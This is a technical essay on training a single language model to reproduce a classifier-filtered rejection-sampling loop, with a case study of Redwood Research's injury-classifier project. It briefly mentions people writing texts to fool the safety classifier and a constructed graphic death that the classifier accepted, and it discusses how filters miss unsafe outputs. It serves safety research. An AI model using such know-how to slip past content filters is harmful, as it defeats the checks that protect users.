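# Training one generator to reproduce a classifier-filtered sampling process, and checking the result

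## Filtered generation and what a single model would have to reproduce

In filtered generation, a language model writes a candidate output, a second model called a classifier scores it for safety, and the system discards any candidate that scores too badly and tries again until one passes. The language model itself doesn't change, but the system may need many samples to produce one output. To avoid this repeated sampling, one can train a single model to behave like the whole loop in one attempt. Training a model to imitate another process is called distillation, and the resulting model is a distilled generator. Judging whether it has succeeded requires knowing exactly what the loop produces, which can be stated briefly and precisely.

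### The base generator and the filter

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It builds a text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole output as the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Let a(y) be the probability that the base generator, the language model before any filtering or further training, gives to output y. This probability also depends on the prompt, which we hold fixed until we discuss how much computation is needed.

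The classifier takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. A threshold converts the score into b(y), which is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, built such a filter from a model that scores how positive a sentence is, and accepted a story only when its last sentence scored above 0.98. Whoever sets the threshold has to make a tradeoff, because a stricter one stops more bad outputs but also more good ones.

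The loop itself is called rejection sampling, and it has three lines:

1. Draw an output y from the base generator.
2. Compute b(y).
3. If b(y) = 1, return y. Otherwise go back to line 1.

As Lambert explains, the name comes from computational statistics, but people who train language models often use it for a different procedure, in which they sample many outputs, score them, and train the model further on the best ones. Unlike the three-line loop, that procedure changes the model.

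### The filtered distribution

Let Z be the probability that a single draw from the base generator passes, which is the sum of a(y)b(y) over all outputs. Z is the base generator's acceptance rate. For the loop to return a particular y on try number k, the first k − 1 draws must all fail, which has probability (1 − Z)^(k−1), and the next draw must be y and must pass, which has probability a(y)b(y). Adding up over every possible k gives

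a(y)b(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = a(y)b(y)/Z.

So the loop's outputs follow the filtered distribution g(y) = a(y)b(y)/Z.

Suppose a generator's outputs are each two tokens long. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. If it is A, the second token is "bad" with probability 0.9 and "ok" with probability 0.1. If it is B, the second token is always "ok". The filter rejects any output containing "bad".

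| Output | Base generator a | Filter b | Filtered distribution g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| A ok | 0.05 | 1 | 0.09 |
| B ok | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 |

Here Z = 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, and the loop needs 1/0.55, or about 1.8, tries on average.

The filtered distribution g is the base generator a conditioned on acceptance. It gives zero probability to every output the filter rejects and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. The scaling factor is the same for every surviving output, so filtering preserves their relative probabilities. "B ok" was ten times as probable as "A ok" before filtering and is ten times as probable after. Kim and colleagues use an example about potatoes to show that this preserves the model's knowledge. If the base generator makes the true sentence that people first cultivated potatoes in South America 100 times as probable as a false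 one that says Africa, and both pass the filter, the true sentence is still 100 times as probable under g.

The other description needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of p from q is

KL(p||q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

This quantity is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under p and its probability under q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of p and q matters because the average covers only draws from p, so an output that p never produces contributes nothing, however probable it is under q.

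Plenty of distributions never violate the filter. One that always answers "B ok" is an example. Among all of them g is the closest to the base generator in KL(p||a), and Kim and colleagues have a proof that takes two lines. On accepted outputs g(y) is just a(y)/Z, so for any p that puts out accepted outputs only,

KL(p||a) = KL(p||g) − log Z.

The last term does not depend on p, and KL(p||g) is never negative and is zero only at p = g. So g is the candidate closest to the base generator, at a distance of exactly −log Z, which is 0.60 nats in the example. Always answering "B ok" gives a distance of 0.69 nats, only slightly more, even though it loses an acceptable output entirely. This suggests that closeness to the base generator is a poor way to detect lost outputs.

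### The filter changes the first token too

A single model cannot copy the filter just by never writing "bad". Deleting "bad" after A and rescaling makes "ok" follow A every time. But "A ok" then has probability 0.5, compared with 0.09 under g, and the distance from the base generator rises to 1.15 nats. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of methods greedy constrained decoding. These methods take little compute and enforce the rule, but they distort the distribution.

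This went wrong because the deletion came too late. The loop discards most outputs starting with A because they fail, so A is rare among the outputs it keeps. To match g, a model writing one token at a time has to multiply the base generator's probability for each next token by the ratio of the chance of eventual acceptance after adding that token to the chance before adding it. For A as the first token, this gives 0.5 × 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.09, the correct value.

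Kim and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which the filter rejects any text containing the word "malaria". Then g must also assign lower probability to openings about mosquitoes and the risks they bring, since those openings tend to lead to the word. A distilled generator therefore has to predict, at every token, how the classifier will treat text that has not been written yet. Kim and colleagues proved, assuming P ≠ NP, that no ordinary language model can match g exactly in every case.

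### What the loop costs

The average number of tries is 1/Z. When Z is near one, the loop adds little computation and there is little reason to replace it. Kim and colleagues picked harder tasks. When a small language model generated 30 tokens of arbitrary text, the output included the string "amazing" with probability 0.0023, or about once in 435 samples. Stories with gloomy openings reached a happy enough ending once in 200. Parys and colleagues put the acceptance rate below 1% in many domains for text that has to follow a formal grammar.

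An average of 435 is also not an upper limit. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that nothing bounds the number of rejections before the first success. In practice a developer caps the number of tries at some C, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − Z)^C, which is 61% when Z = 0.005 and C = 100. When they all fail, the system must return something else, such as a refusal or the least bad candidate, so its outputs no longer follow g. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a related loop on single steps of reasoning problems, with a cap of five proposals per step. Under the mildest guidance they tried, all five failed in about 46% of steps.

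All of this applies to each prompt separately, with its own Z, and the average of 1/Z can be far larger than one over the average Z. If 99 prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.9 and one has a rate of 0.001, the average number of tries per prompt is 11.1, although the average acceptance rate of 0.89 would suggest 1.1. The single hard prompt uses 90% of all the sampling. With a safety filter, the hard prompts will tend to be the ones that pull the base generator towards unsafe text, so a service can be fast in ordinary testing and slow on the prompts where the filter is needed. Sampling many candidates in parallel shortens the wait but saves no computation.

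Parys and colleagues built a more efficient exact sampler, which records every beginning that cannot lead to a valid text and never generates it again. In tests where the model wrote inputs for finding software bugs, its rejection rate fell to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, while a simpler sampler's was still above 99% after 1,000. But most of the gain comes from detecting partway through a text that no valid ending remains, which is possible with a grammar but generally not with a classifier that scores finished stories.

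Distillation adds computation during training but reduces it during use, because the distilled generator needs only one sample per output. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned in 2021 to follow its injury filter with a distillation step.

### Two ways to train the single model

Call the model in training π. It usually starts as a copy of the base generator.

Reinforcement learning treats each output as an action that earns a number, the reward, and adjusts the model so that its average reward goes up. If the reward is b(y), the average reward of π is simply the acceptance rate of π. The adjustment uses a policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). The gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's parameters is

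average over y drawn from π of [ r(y) × ∇ log π(y) ],

where r(y) is the reward and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. The formula follows from the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π, which turns a sum over all possible texts into an average that one can estimate from samples. So the recipe is: sample some outputs, score them, and shift the parameters towards each output in proportion to its reward. The classifier only has to return a number; nobody needs to look inside it.

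With a reward of zero or one, a rejected sample produces no shift. Lambert describes the usual fix, which is to subtract a baseline such as the average reward of recent samples. Rejected outputs then count as negative, and the model moves away from them. The baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected direction, but it cannot help if no sample passes. At an acceptance rate of 0.0023, about four in five batches of 100 samples contain no accepted output, and the model learns nothing from them.

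The alternative is to fine-tune on accepted samples. The developer filters the base generator's outputs and trains the model on the texts that pass, using ordinary supervised training. These texts are draws from g, and Kim and colleagues show that training on them minimises KL(g||π). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the trained model's distribution converges to g.

On any one prompt, the two methods take their first step in the same direction, because π is still the base generator and the accepted samples are the same. After that, fine-tuning keeps the fixed target g, while reinforcement learning samples from a model that has already changed. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning's implicit target as the current model conditioned on success, which changes during training. This change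 would do no harm if each update preserved the proportions among successful outputs, but real updates are noisy and approximate, so errors accumulate in the target.

The two-token generator drifts even without noise. Training adjusts one parameter for the first token and another for what follows A, using the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. The fastest way to raise that rate is to stop writing A. When A's share has fallen to 9%, its share in g, "bad" still follows A 86% of the time, so "A ok" makes up only 1.3% of the output. Training continues until the generator writes only "B ok".

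This result is perfect by the standard of average reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the general point that every distribution that never violates the filter earns the maximum reward of one, whether it repeats a single accepted output forever or equals g, so the reward alone does not favor either. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for average reward can, in practice, leave much of a model's probability on single outputs. The standard countermeasure is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the base generator.

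Fine-tuning needs accepted samples, which can be rare. Kim and colleagues had to draw about a million texts from their base generator to get some 2,300 that contained "amazing". Fine-tuning is also weak at teaching a model to avoid a word. The training texts all lack the word, but nothing in them marks it as forbidden, and Kim and colleagues expect that making it much rarer would take a huge dataset.

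### Where the copy can go wrong

A distilled generator can still produce outputs that the filter would reject. Language models give every token a probability above zero, so training can make these outputs very rare but cannot rule them out. The violation rate is the share of the generator's outputs that the classifier rejects.

It can also drop acceptable outputs, as the two-token generator did with "A ok". No violation rate will show it.

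The two directions of KL divergence distinguish these failures. Forward KL, KL(g||π), averages over outputs of the filtered distribution g, so it grows when π gives acceptable outputs too little probability. Reverse KL, KL(π||g), averages over outputs of π, so it grows when π produces outputs that g never would. Suppose π matches g except that 1% of the time it writes "A bad". Forward KL is then 0.01 nats and reverse KL is infinite. For the generator that always writes "B ok", forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is about 0.1. Dymetman points out that every standard language model gives some probability to rejected outputs, so reverse KL to g is always infinite and cannot serve as a training objective, while forward KL can.

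The remaining failure affects even a model that copies g perfectly, because the model also reproduces the classifier's mistakes. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that weighting a generator's outputs by a well-calibrated probability of correctness amounts to conditioning on correctness itself, but that learned verifiers can be miscalibrated and can do badly outside the domain they were trained on. A filter built on such a verifier conditions on acceptance, which is the same as safety only to the extent that the classifier is right. Filtering can even make unsafe outputs that the classifier misses more common, because dividing by Z scales up the probability of every accepted output. For example, if people would judge "B ok" unsafe but the classifier accepts it, filtering raises the rate of this unsafe output from 50% to 91%. A distilled generator that reproduced this faithfully would still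 have a violation rate of zero as measured by the classifier.

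## Redwood Research's injury filter: a two-step plan whose second step was dropped

In August 2021, Redwood Research started work on a language model that could continue a piece of fiction without ever describing someone getting injured, and without writing noticeably worse. It published its plan that September. The choice of injuries was arbitrary. They stood in for whatever a future AI system must never do, and they were convenient because untrained people can recognise an injury in a story but no simple program can.

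### The plan

The team planned to pay people to label whether story continuations involved injury, train a classifier on the labels, and use it to filter a generator's outputs. They would then distil the filtered generator into a single model, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward.

The distillation step was planned partly for speed, because running a generator and a classifier repeatedly for a single sentence might be too slow to compete with an unfiltered model. The other reason came from the future problem that the project was meant to imitate. In that problem, developers have a reliable but slow way to tell whether an output is catastrophic, such as asking a person to study it. They can't study every output, so they train a classifier to give the same verdict quickly. The classifier has to be conservative, rejecting many harmless outputs if necessary but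 never accepting a dangerous one. Finally, they train the system itself until it has "internalized" the classifier's standard. In the injury project, the labellers stood in for the slow method, and the distilled generator would have been the system that had internalised the standard.

Redwood also expected to be able to measure quite precisely how well the distillation worked, because checking an output with a classifier is far cheaper than paying a person to check it.

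### The filter as built

The team built the filter but did not go on to train the distilled generator. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, and the figures below come from its third version. The base generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained further on fan fiction. It read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The team had mistakenly picked the training stories in alphabetical order, so a great many of them were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When a man in the prompt asked the narrator's name, the generator answered "Alex" about 70% of the time.

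The classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a language model designed to analyze text rather than generate it, with about a ninth as many parameters as the generator. The team trained it on 166,210 labelled examples. Only about 2.4% of the generator's completions on random prompts contained an injury, so the team searched for violent passages to raise the share of examples with injuries to 10% in the classifier's original training data.

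Under the labelling rule, a completion was injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already in the prompt was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted, but damage to robots and skeletons did not. Labellers could also answer "Unsure", which the team treated as an injury in training to make the classifier more likely to reject completions.

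The team trained four versions of the classifier. For three of them, it replaced some of the ordinary examples with texts that people had written or altered to fool earlier versions. This adversarial training was the paper's main subject, but it made little difference to how much the filter rejected or how good the accepted completions were. With all four versions, the loop tried up to 100 completions and returned nothing if none passed.

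### Setting the threshold

The classifier scored each completion from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning an injury was more likely, and the filter accepted only completions that scored below the threshold. The team wanted the lowest threshold that would not harm the quality of the writing. It measured quality as the share of comparisons in which a person preferred the filtered generator's completion to the base generator's, counting a tie as half a win. A share of 50% therefore meant no loss of quality.

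The team collected one set of human judgements and reused it for every candidate threshold, because collecting new judgements each time would have been slow. For each prompt, people compared between 4 and 100 pairs of completions, all from the base generator, and said which of each pair was better. To test a threshold, the team computed how often the completions that passed it had won their comparisons. This works because the filtered generator's outputs are the base generator's accepted outputs, so the judgements already covered them. If none of a prompt's completions passed, the prompt counted as a loss. The team then chose the lowest threshold at which the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for quality stayed above 48%.

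The thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%. These aren't real probabilities of injury, since Redwood had described an early version of the classifier as "extremely uncalibrated". The public demonstration in September 2021 used a threshold of 10%.

While developing the classifiers, the team had set thresholds with a quicker rule, allowing a KL divergence of 0.5 between the filtered generator and the base generator. For a single prompt this divergence is −log Z, so 0.5 nats corresponds to an acceptance rate of 61%. According to an appendix to the paper, the team also used this rule to set the final thresholds. The main text instead says they used the human comparisons, and a footnote there says that the final experiment used a different method.

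As a check, the team ran each of the four classifiers' filters on 5,000 prompts and compared one filtered completion per prompt with one from the base generator. Quality ranged from 49.2% to 49.6%, and was 49.4% ± 0.7 points for the last classifier. Depending on the classifier, 3 to 13 prompts had no accepted completion in 100 tries.

These scores understate the filter's effect on quality because many of the comparisons were automatic ties. If the base generator's completion also passes the filter, both completions come from the same filtered distribution and neither can be better on average, so the team scored such pairs as ties without asking anyone. The filters rejected about 30% of completions on random prompts, so about 70% of the comparisons were ties, and a filter that lost all the rest would still have scored 35%. A score of 49.4% therefore means that the filtered completions won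 about 48% of the comparisons in which the filter could make a difference. The conference version by Ziegler and colleagues gives the share rejected as about 25%, which barely changes this estimate. The loss in those comparisons was small, but three to four times the loss in the headline score.

The task made filtering easier, because a story can continue in many equally good ways and a filter can discard a quarter of them with little loss of quality. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, agreed with this point in a podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022). He guessed that such a conservative filter would significantly reduce performance on tasks that require steering in a particular direction. He also conceded that the Alex Rider mistake might have made the base generator worse, and so easier to match.

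### How much time distillation would have saved

The filters rejected about 30% of completions on random prompts, but 50 to 60% of those the loop proposed, because it sampled hard prompts more often. At that rejection rate, the loop makes 2 to 2.5 tries per prompt on average. With the last classifier, 13 prompts (0.26%) never got an accepted completion. Those prompts would have used 1,300 samples, at least a tenth of the total.

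Accepted completions are also most suspect on those hard prompts. Redwood noted in 2021 that if the classifier rejects 99 completions and accepts the hundredth, it may be unusually likely to be wrong about the hundredth. A developer could make the filter stricter after each rejection, but the slowest prompts would then take even longer.

Still, even a perfect distilled generator would have cut the sampling only by a factor of 2 to 2.5, a modest saving compared with what is possible on the tasks described earlier, where an exact loop needs hundreds of samples per output. In their paper, Ziegler and colleagues mention the distillation step only to say that one could fine-tune the generator with reinforcement learning if the loop were too slow in production.

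The saving would have been larger for longer texts, but the team never tried to write whole stories. Suppose each sentence of a ten-sentence story has a 70% chance of passing, independently of the others. If the loop accepts or rejects only whole stories, 2.8% of them pass, and getting one takes 35 tries on average. Filtering each sentence as it is generated would avoid most of these tries, but it would produce a different distribution, for the same reason that deleting "bad" did in the two-token example.

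### The argument for stopping at the filter

In May 2022 Redwood Research explained why it had dropped the distillation step. The team had started looking into reinforcement learning and concluded that it would need to invent special algorithms to train a generator reliable enough to work without a filter. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which very rare failures hardly affect. The team estimated that the filtered generator described an injury only a few times in 100,000 completions. At that rate, a batch of several thousand samples will usually contain no failures for training to correct.

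Redwood thought the second step would mainly make generation faster, and that there was an easier way to do that. The developer would use ordinary reinforcement learning until 99.9% of the generator's completions passed the filter, and would keep the filter to catch the rest. To make the filter fast, the developer would build the classifier into the generator as an extra output head. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and a final layer, the head, turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token. A second head could turn the same numbers into an injury score with almost no extra computation. With an acceptance rate of 0.999, sampling until a completion passes takes 1/0.999, or about 1.001, tries on average, hence Redwood's estimate of 0.1% extra computation.

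Redwood never built this, as it said in a footnote. It also wrote there that it expected a further loss, hopefully small, from making one model do both jobs, and that LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, already combined a generator and a classifier in this way. Kim and colleagues later developed training followed by filtering as a method in its own right.

The reasoning is sound. Human judgement is too slow to apply to every output, so it has to be turned into a fast classifier. Once the classifier is fast enough to run on every output, and as long as a rejected draft does no harm, distilling it into the generator adds no safety beyond what the filter already provides. This also answers the argument from analogy, in which internalising the standard was a necessary stage.

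The numbers are weaker because the 0.1% figure assumes that failures are spread evenly over prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 never yields an accepted completion and the others all pass on the first try, the average acceptance rate is still 99.9%. But with a cap of 100 tries, the loop draws 1,099 samples for 1,000 prompts, about 10% more than one per prompt. Redwood's own filter had a few prompts of this kind. Reinforcement learning might fix them by carrying over what the model learns on easier prompts, but nobody tested that.

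The 99.9% is itself a guess, because the team never trained the generator against the classifier. It did use reinforcement learning for another task, training a model to write texts that two classifiers would disagree about, and ran into mode collapse, in which the model's outputs became too similar to one another. The reward was different, so this is only weak evidence about the injury task, but it suggests a loss of variety that the 0.1% doesn't measure. A filter placed after training can remove bad completions but can't restore good ones that the generator has stopped writing. The combined system would therefore be as safe as the original filter, as measured by the classifier, but its stories could be duller.

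The case for needing special algorithms is also less clear than it looks, because the filter was so conservative. Only about 2.4% of the base generator's completions contained an injury, so roughly nine in ten of the completions that the classifier rejected were harmless. If that mix stayed the same after training, a distilled generator with a violation rate of 0.1% would write an injury that the classifier could catch about once in 10,000 completions. That is perhaps two to five times worse than the filtered generator, but it would be good enough for some uses without a filter.

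Redwood later added a note to this part of its post saying that these questions were "more subtle than we thought" and that it no longer completely stood by its claims.

### The team's second thoughts

By September 2022 the team was disappointed with the project. Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that it had fallen well short of its aim of building a system with no known failures. He listed the decision to make a classifier the end product among the things he would have changed.

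He complained that the classifier could let an injury through simply because it didn't understand that the passage implied one, however well it had been trained to reject injuries. A bigger model would understand more and fail less, but Redwood would learn nothing from that improvement about how to stop a capable system from doing something it is able to do, which is what Redwood wanted to study.

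The problem was already visible in Redwood Research's 2021 post. In one example, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the classifier accepted the completion "A few did. And they were successful." To test whether language models understood the sentence, the team had several of them continue the story. The smaller ones carried on as if nothing bad had happened to Fil, while the largest version of GPT-3 continued it correctly. Redwood decided not to count such cases as failures if the generator did not understand them either, but admitted that it had no precise definition of understanding.

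In 2022, Redwood Research proposed a remedy that would count only injuries the text describes vividly and make a fine-tuned generator the end product. A classifier that understands nothing will miss injuries, but a generator with the same failing will almost never describe one vividly, because doing so takes some skill. So if a fine-tuned generator still describes injuries vividly, it presumably knows enough to avoid them, and the fault lies in its training.

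Changing the end product would not have achieved this by itself. Under the original plan, the generator's reward would have come from the classifier, so the generator would have inherited the classifier's misunderstandings. Much of the expected benefit therefore comes from the narrower definition, since vivid injuries should be harder to overlook. The classifier could still miss them, however, as a team member had by then constructed a graphic death that it accepted.

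Ziegler had also expressed doubts a month earlier, telling Filan that even a narrow definition of injury would not quite make the failures coherent or deliberate. When the base generator describes an injury, it is only continuing the story plausibly. That takes competence but no planning, whereas Redwood was worried about catastrophes that a system could hardly cause by accident.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they answer different questions. In May the question was how to get safe completions efficiently, and a filter is a good way to do that. In September it was which experiment would have taught the team most about training. The filter was a poor choice for that because it leaves the generator unchanged, so the project produced no evidence about whether training can remove a behaviour from a model that is capable of it.

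One commenter on the post had assumed that the classifier was a step toward a fine-tuned generator, and suggested building one and measuring it both alone and with the classifier. Another recommended DIRECTOR, a method from Meta in which a classifier estimates at every token whether the text will turn out unacceptable, so the model can avoid such text before finishing the sentence. A third asked why the project was over. dmz replied that changing the task and switching to a fine-tuned generator would basically mean starting from scratch, and that the team could learn faster on simpler tasks, where a program could detect the failures.

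## Using the classifier as a reward: what the training aims at

Redwood never trained its generator against the injury classifier, but we can work out algebraically what that training would have aimed at, given how the developer turns the classifier's score into a reward and the weight of the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derived the general case in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The examples below use an acceptance rate of Z = 0.7 for a typical story prompt, because Redwood's filters accepted about 70% of completions on random prompts.

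### Acceptance alone

If the reward is b(y) and there is no penalty, a generator that continues every story with "He looked out of the window." gets the maximum average reward, just as the filtered distribution g does.

Korbak and colleagues call this kind of repetition "distribution collapse", and they argue that neither poor exploration nor a flawed reward causes it. Average reward doesn't measure variety, so a generator could maximise it by repeating one excellent sentence forever, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They list translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue among the tasks where researchers had already seen this kind of training make text more repetitive and less fluent.

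With a pass/fail reward, many distributions earn the maximum, collapsed or not, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. Two theoretical papers disagree about that outcome. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, a policy gradient on this reward needs no penalty to reach the always-accepted distribution closest to the base generator, among those the model can represent. That distribution is g if the model can represent g. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) concludes that collapse is unavoidable, even when all acceptable outputs earn the same reward.

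The results differ because they assume different update steps. In Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, each step replaces the current model with its own filtered version, then finds the nearest model that the architecture can represent. Filtering preserves the proportions among the outputs it keeps, so they don't drift from step to step. Sinha and colleagues analysed ordinary gradient steps on a model with one adjustable number per output. Each step changes an output's number in proportion to that output's current probability, so the more common of two equally good outputs becomes even more common relative to the other.

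For example, suppose a generator produces three outputs with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the filter rejects the third. Filtering keeps the ratio between the two accepted outputs at six to one. If the model instead follows the exact gradient until its violation rate is 0.1%, the ratio grows to about 100 to one. The ratio changes more slowly as violations disappear, because a generator whose outputs all pass has no reward left to gain. A developer who stops training early would therefore lose some variety but not all of it.

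Shenfeld and colleagues also ran experiments, training a language model with 3 billion parameters on a pass/fail reward without a KL penalty. The model moved less far from its starting point than models that reached the same accuracy through supervised training on outside answers. This doesn't settle the question here, because fine-tuning on accepted samples uses the base generator's own texts rather than outside answers, and because a model can stay close to the base generator and still lose outputs, as the two-token example showed.

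### The penalised objective and its optimum

The usual remedy is to subtract a KL penalty, which gives the objective

J(π) = average of b(y) over y drawn from π − β KL(π||a).

The weight β is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of distance from the base generator. To find the best π, write both terms as one sum over outputs:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [b(y) − β log(π(y)/a(y))].

Take out a factor of −β and move b(y)/β inside the logarithm:

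J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (a(y) exp(b(y)/β))].

The sum looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms a(y)exp(b(y)/β) don't add up to one. Call their total N, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = a(y) exp(b(y)/β) / N.

Substituting this gives

J(π) = β log N − β KL(π||π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the single optimum, and raising the penalised reward is the same as reducing the reverse KL from π to π*.

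In the injury example with β = 0.165, the base generator scores 0.70, its acceptance rate, because its penalty is zero. If the window sentence had a probability of one in a billion under the base generator, a generator that always wrote it would be 20.7 nats away from the base and would score 1 − 0.165 × 20.7, or about −2.4. The filtered distribution scores 0.9411, and the optimum π* scores 0.9413.

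With a pass/fail reward, exp(b(y)/β) is exp(1/β) for every accepted output and 1 for every rejected one. The optimum therefore keeps the base generator's proportions among accepted outputs, as g does, and also among rejected ones. Training should change only the balance between the two groups. More generally, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that any two outputs with equal rewards have the same probability ratio at the optimum as in the base generator, whatever the value of β.

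As β approaches 0, exp(1/β) grows without limit, the rejected group's share vanishes, and π* approaches the filtered distribution, a(y)b(y)/Z. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) states this as a lemma. The paper also points out that the part of the reverse KL's gradient that comes from the reward has a factor of 1/β. Shrinking β to get closer to the filtered distribution therefore makes this part outweigh the part that preserves variety, and at β = 0 nothing preserves it.

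In the scores above, the filtered distribution and the window sentence both earn a reward of 1, so only the penalty separates them. The gap is about 3.4 at β = 0.165 but only 0.02 at β = 0.001. A smaller β moves the optimum closer to the filtered distribution, but it also reduces how much the score falls when the generator drops acceptable outputs.

Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning reduces variety. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the reverse KL, which only weakly penalises a model for missing some of the target's outputs, and they also trained with the forward KL on Lean proofs. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model can fit its target under either divergence, and that the target often has little variety. This objection is weaker for a pass/fail filter, because the target is as varied as g. So if a generator trained this way becomes repetitive,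 the optimisation has gone wrong.

### The violation rate that β buys

Each rejected output has probability a(y)/N under π*, and together the rejected outputs make up 1 − Z of the base generator. N is the total weight of both groups, so the violation rate at the optimum is

v = (1 − Z) / [(1 − Z) + Z exp(1/β)].

For Z = 0.7, a violation rate of one in 1,000 requires exp(1/β) to be about 428, so β must be about 0.165. A rate of one in 100,000 requires β of about 0.094. The exponential makes strictness look easy to achieve, since cutting violations a hundredfold requires reducing β by less than half.

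The rate never reaches zero while β is positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output some probability if the base generator does, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The guarantee is weak, because a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ would satisfy it. For a safety filter, the same result is a drawback, because the outputs that the filter rejects also keep some probability.

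A bigger difficulty is that the developer normally chooses one β for all prompts, while Z varies from prompt to prompt. The formula gives these violation rates:

| Acceptance rate Z of the prompt | β = 0.165 | β = 0.094 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.026% | 0.0003% |
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 0.022% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 0.24% |

Suppose the 13 prompts on which Redwood's last filter accepted nothing had an acceptance rate of 0.01, and the other 4,987 had a rate of 0.7. At β = 0.165, those 13 would account for about a third of all violations. A distilled generator would sometimes return rejected completions for them, which the loop would never do. The developer should therefore choose β for the hardest prompts that matter. At an acceptance rate of Z = 0.01, limiting violations to one in 1,000 completions requires a β of about 0.087.

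All these figures describe the optimum. Training may stop well short of it, and an ordinary language model may be unable to represent the target exactly, as Kim and colleagues proved for g.

### Three rewards, three targets

So far the reward has depended only on whether the filter accepts the output. A developer might prefer to use the classifier's score, because it distinguishes outputs that narrowly fail from those that fail badly. Let s(y) be the probability that the classifier assigns to output y being safe. For Redwood's classifier, s would be one minus the injury score, and a threshold of 0.2% means that the filter accepts only outputs with s above 0.998.

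The derivation of π* still holds if any other reward replaces b. Using s gives a target proportional to a(y)exp(s(y)/β), and using log s gives one proportional to a(y)s(y)^(1/β), since exp(log s(y)/β) = s(y)^(1/β). At β = 1, the second target is proportional to a(y)s(y), the base generator's probability of y times the classifier's probability that y is safe. Korbak and colleagues derive this target in their appendix by applying Bayes' rule.

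To see how different these targets are, suppose a prompt has three possible completions: a calm one, an ambiguous one and a violent one.

| Completion | Base generator | s | Pass/fail, β = 0.165 | s, β = 0.165 | log s, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 70% | 0.9995 | 99.9% | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Ambiguous | 27% | 0.95 | 0.09% | 22.2% | 26.7% |
| Violent | 3% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

The filter would reject both the ambiguous and the violent completion, so the violation rate measured against the filter is 0.1% for the pass/fail reward, 22% for s and 27% for log s. A developer who trained on log s and then checked the generator against the threshold would think training had failed, even if the model had fitted its target perfectly.

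The log-probability target is still defensible, because with accurate scores it amounts to conditioning on safety, as Fadeeva and colleagues observed of verifiers. But when the evidence is uncertain, conditioning only makes doubtful outputs rarer. The violent completion keeps a tenth of its original weight because its classifier score is a 10% chance of being harmless. If all the scores were accurate, people would find an injury in 4.1% of the base generator's completions, 1.7% of those under log s at β = 1, and 0.06% of those under the pass/fail reward. However, log s also keeps nearly all of the ambiguous writing, 95% of which is harmless. Redwood's threshold discards that writing on purpose, and Redwood's classifier was too poorly calibrated for Bayes' rule to justify treating a(y)s(y) as conditioning on safety.

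As β decreases, the target approaches g only with the pass/fail reward. With s or log s as the reward, the target concentrates on whichever outputs score highest, even if they score only slightly higher than the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, at the commonly used β of 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as probable as another that was equally likely to begin with. Such differences may be meaningless among completions that already pass the filter.

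One drawback of the pass/fail reward is that it treats an output that barely passes the same as one that passes easily. Some later training of chat models used rewards that steer outputs away from the threshold.

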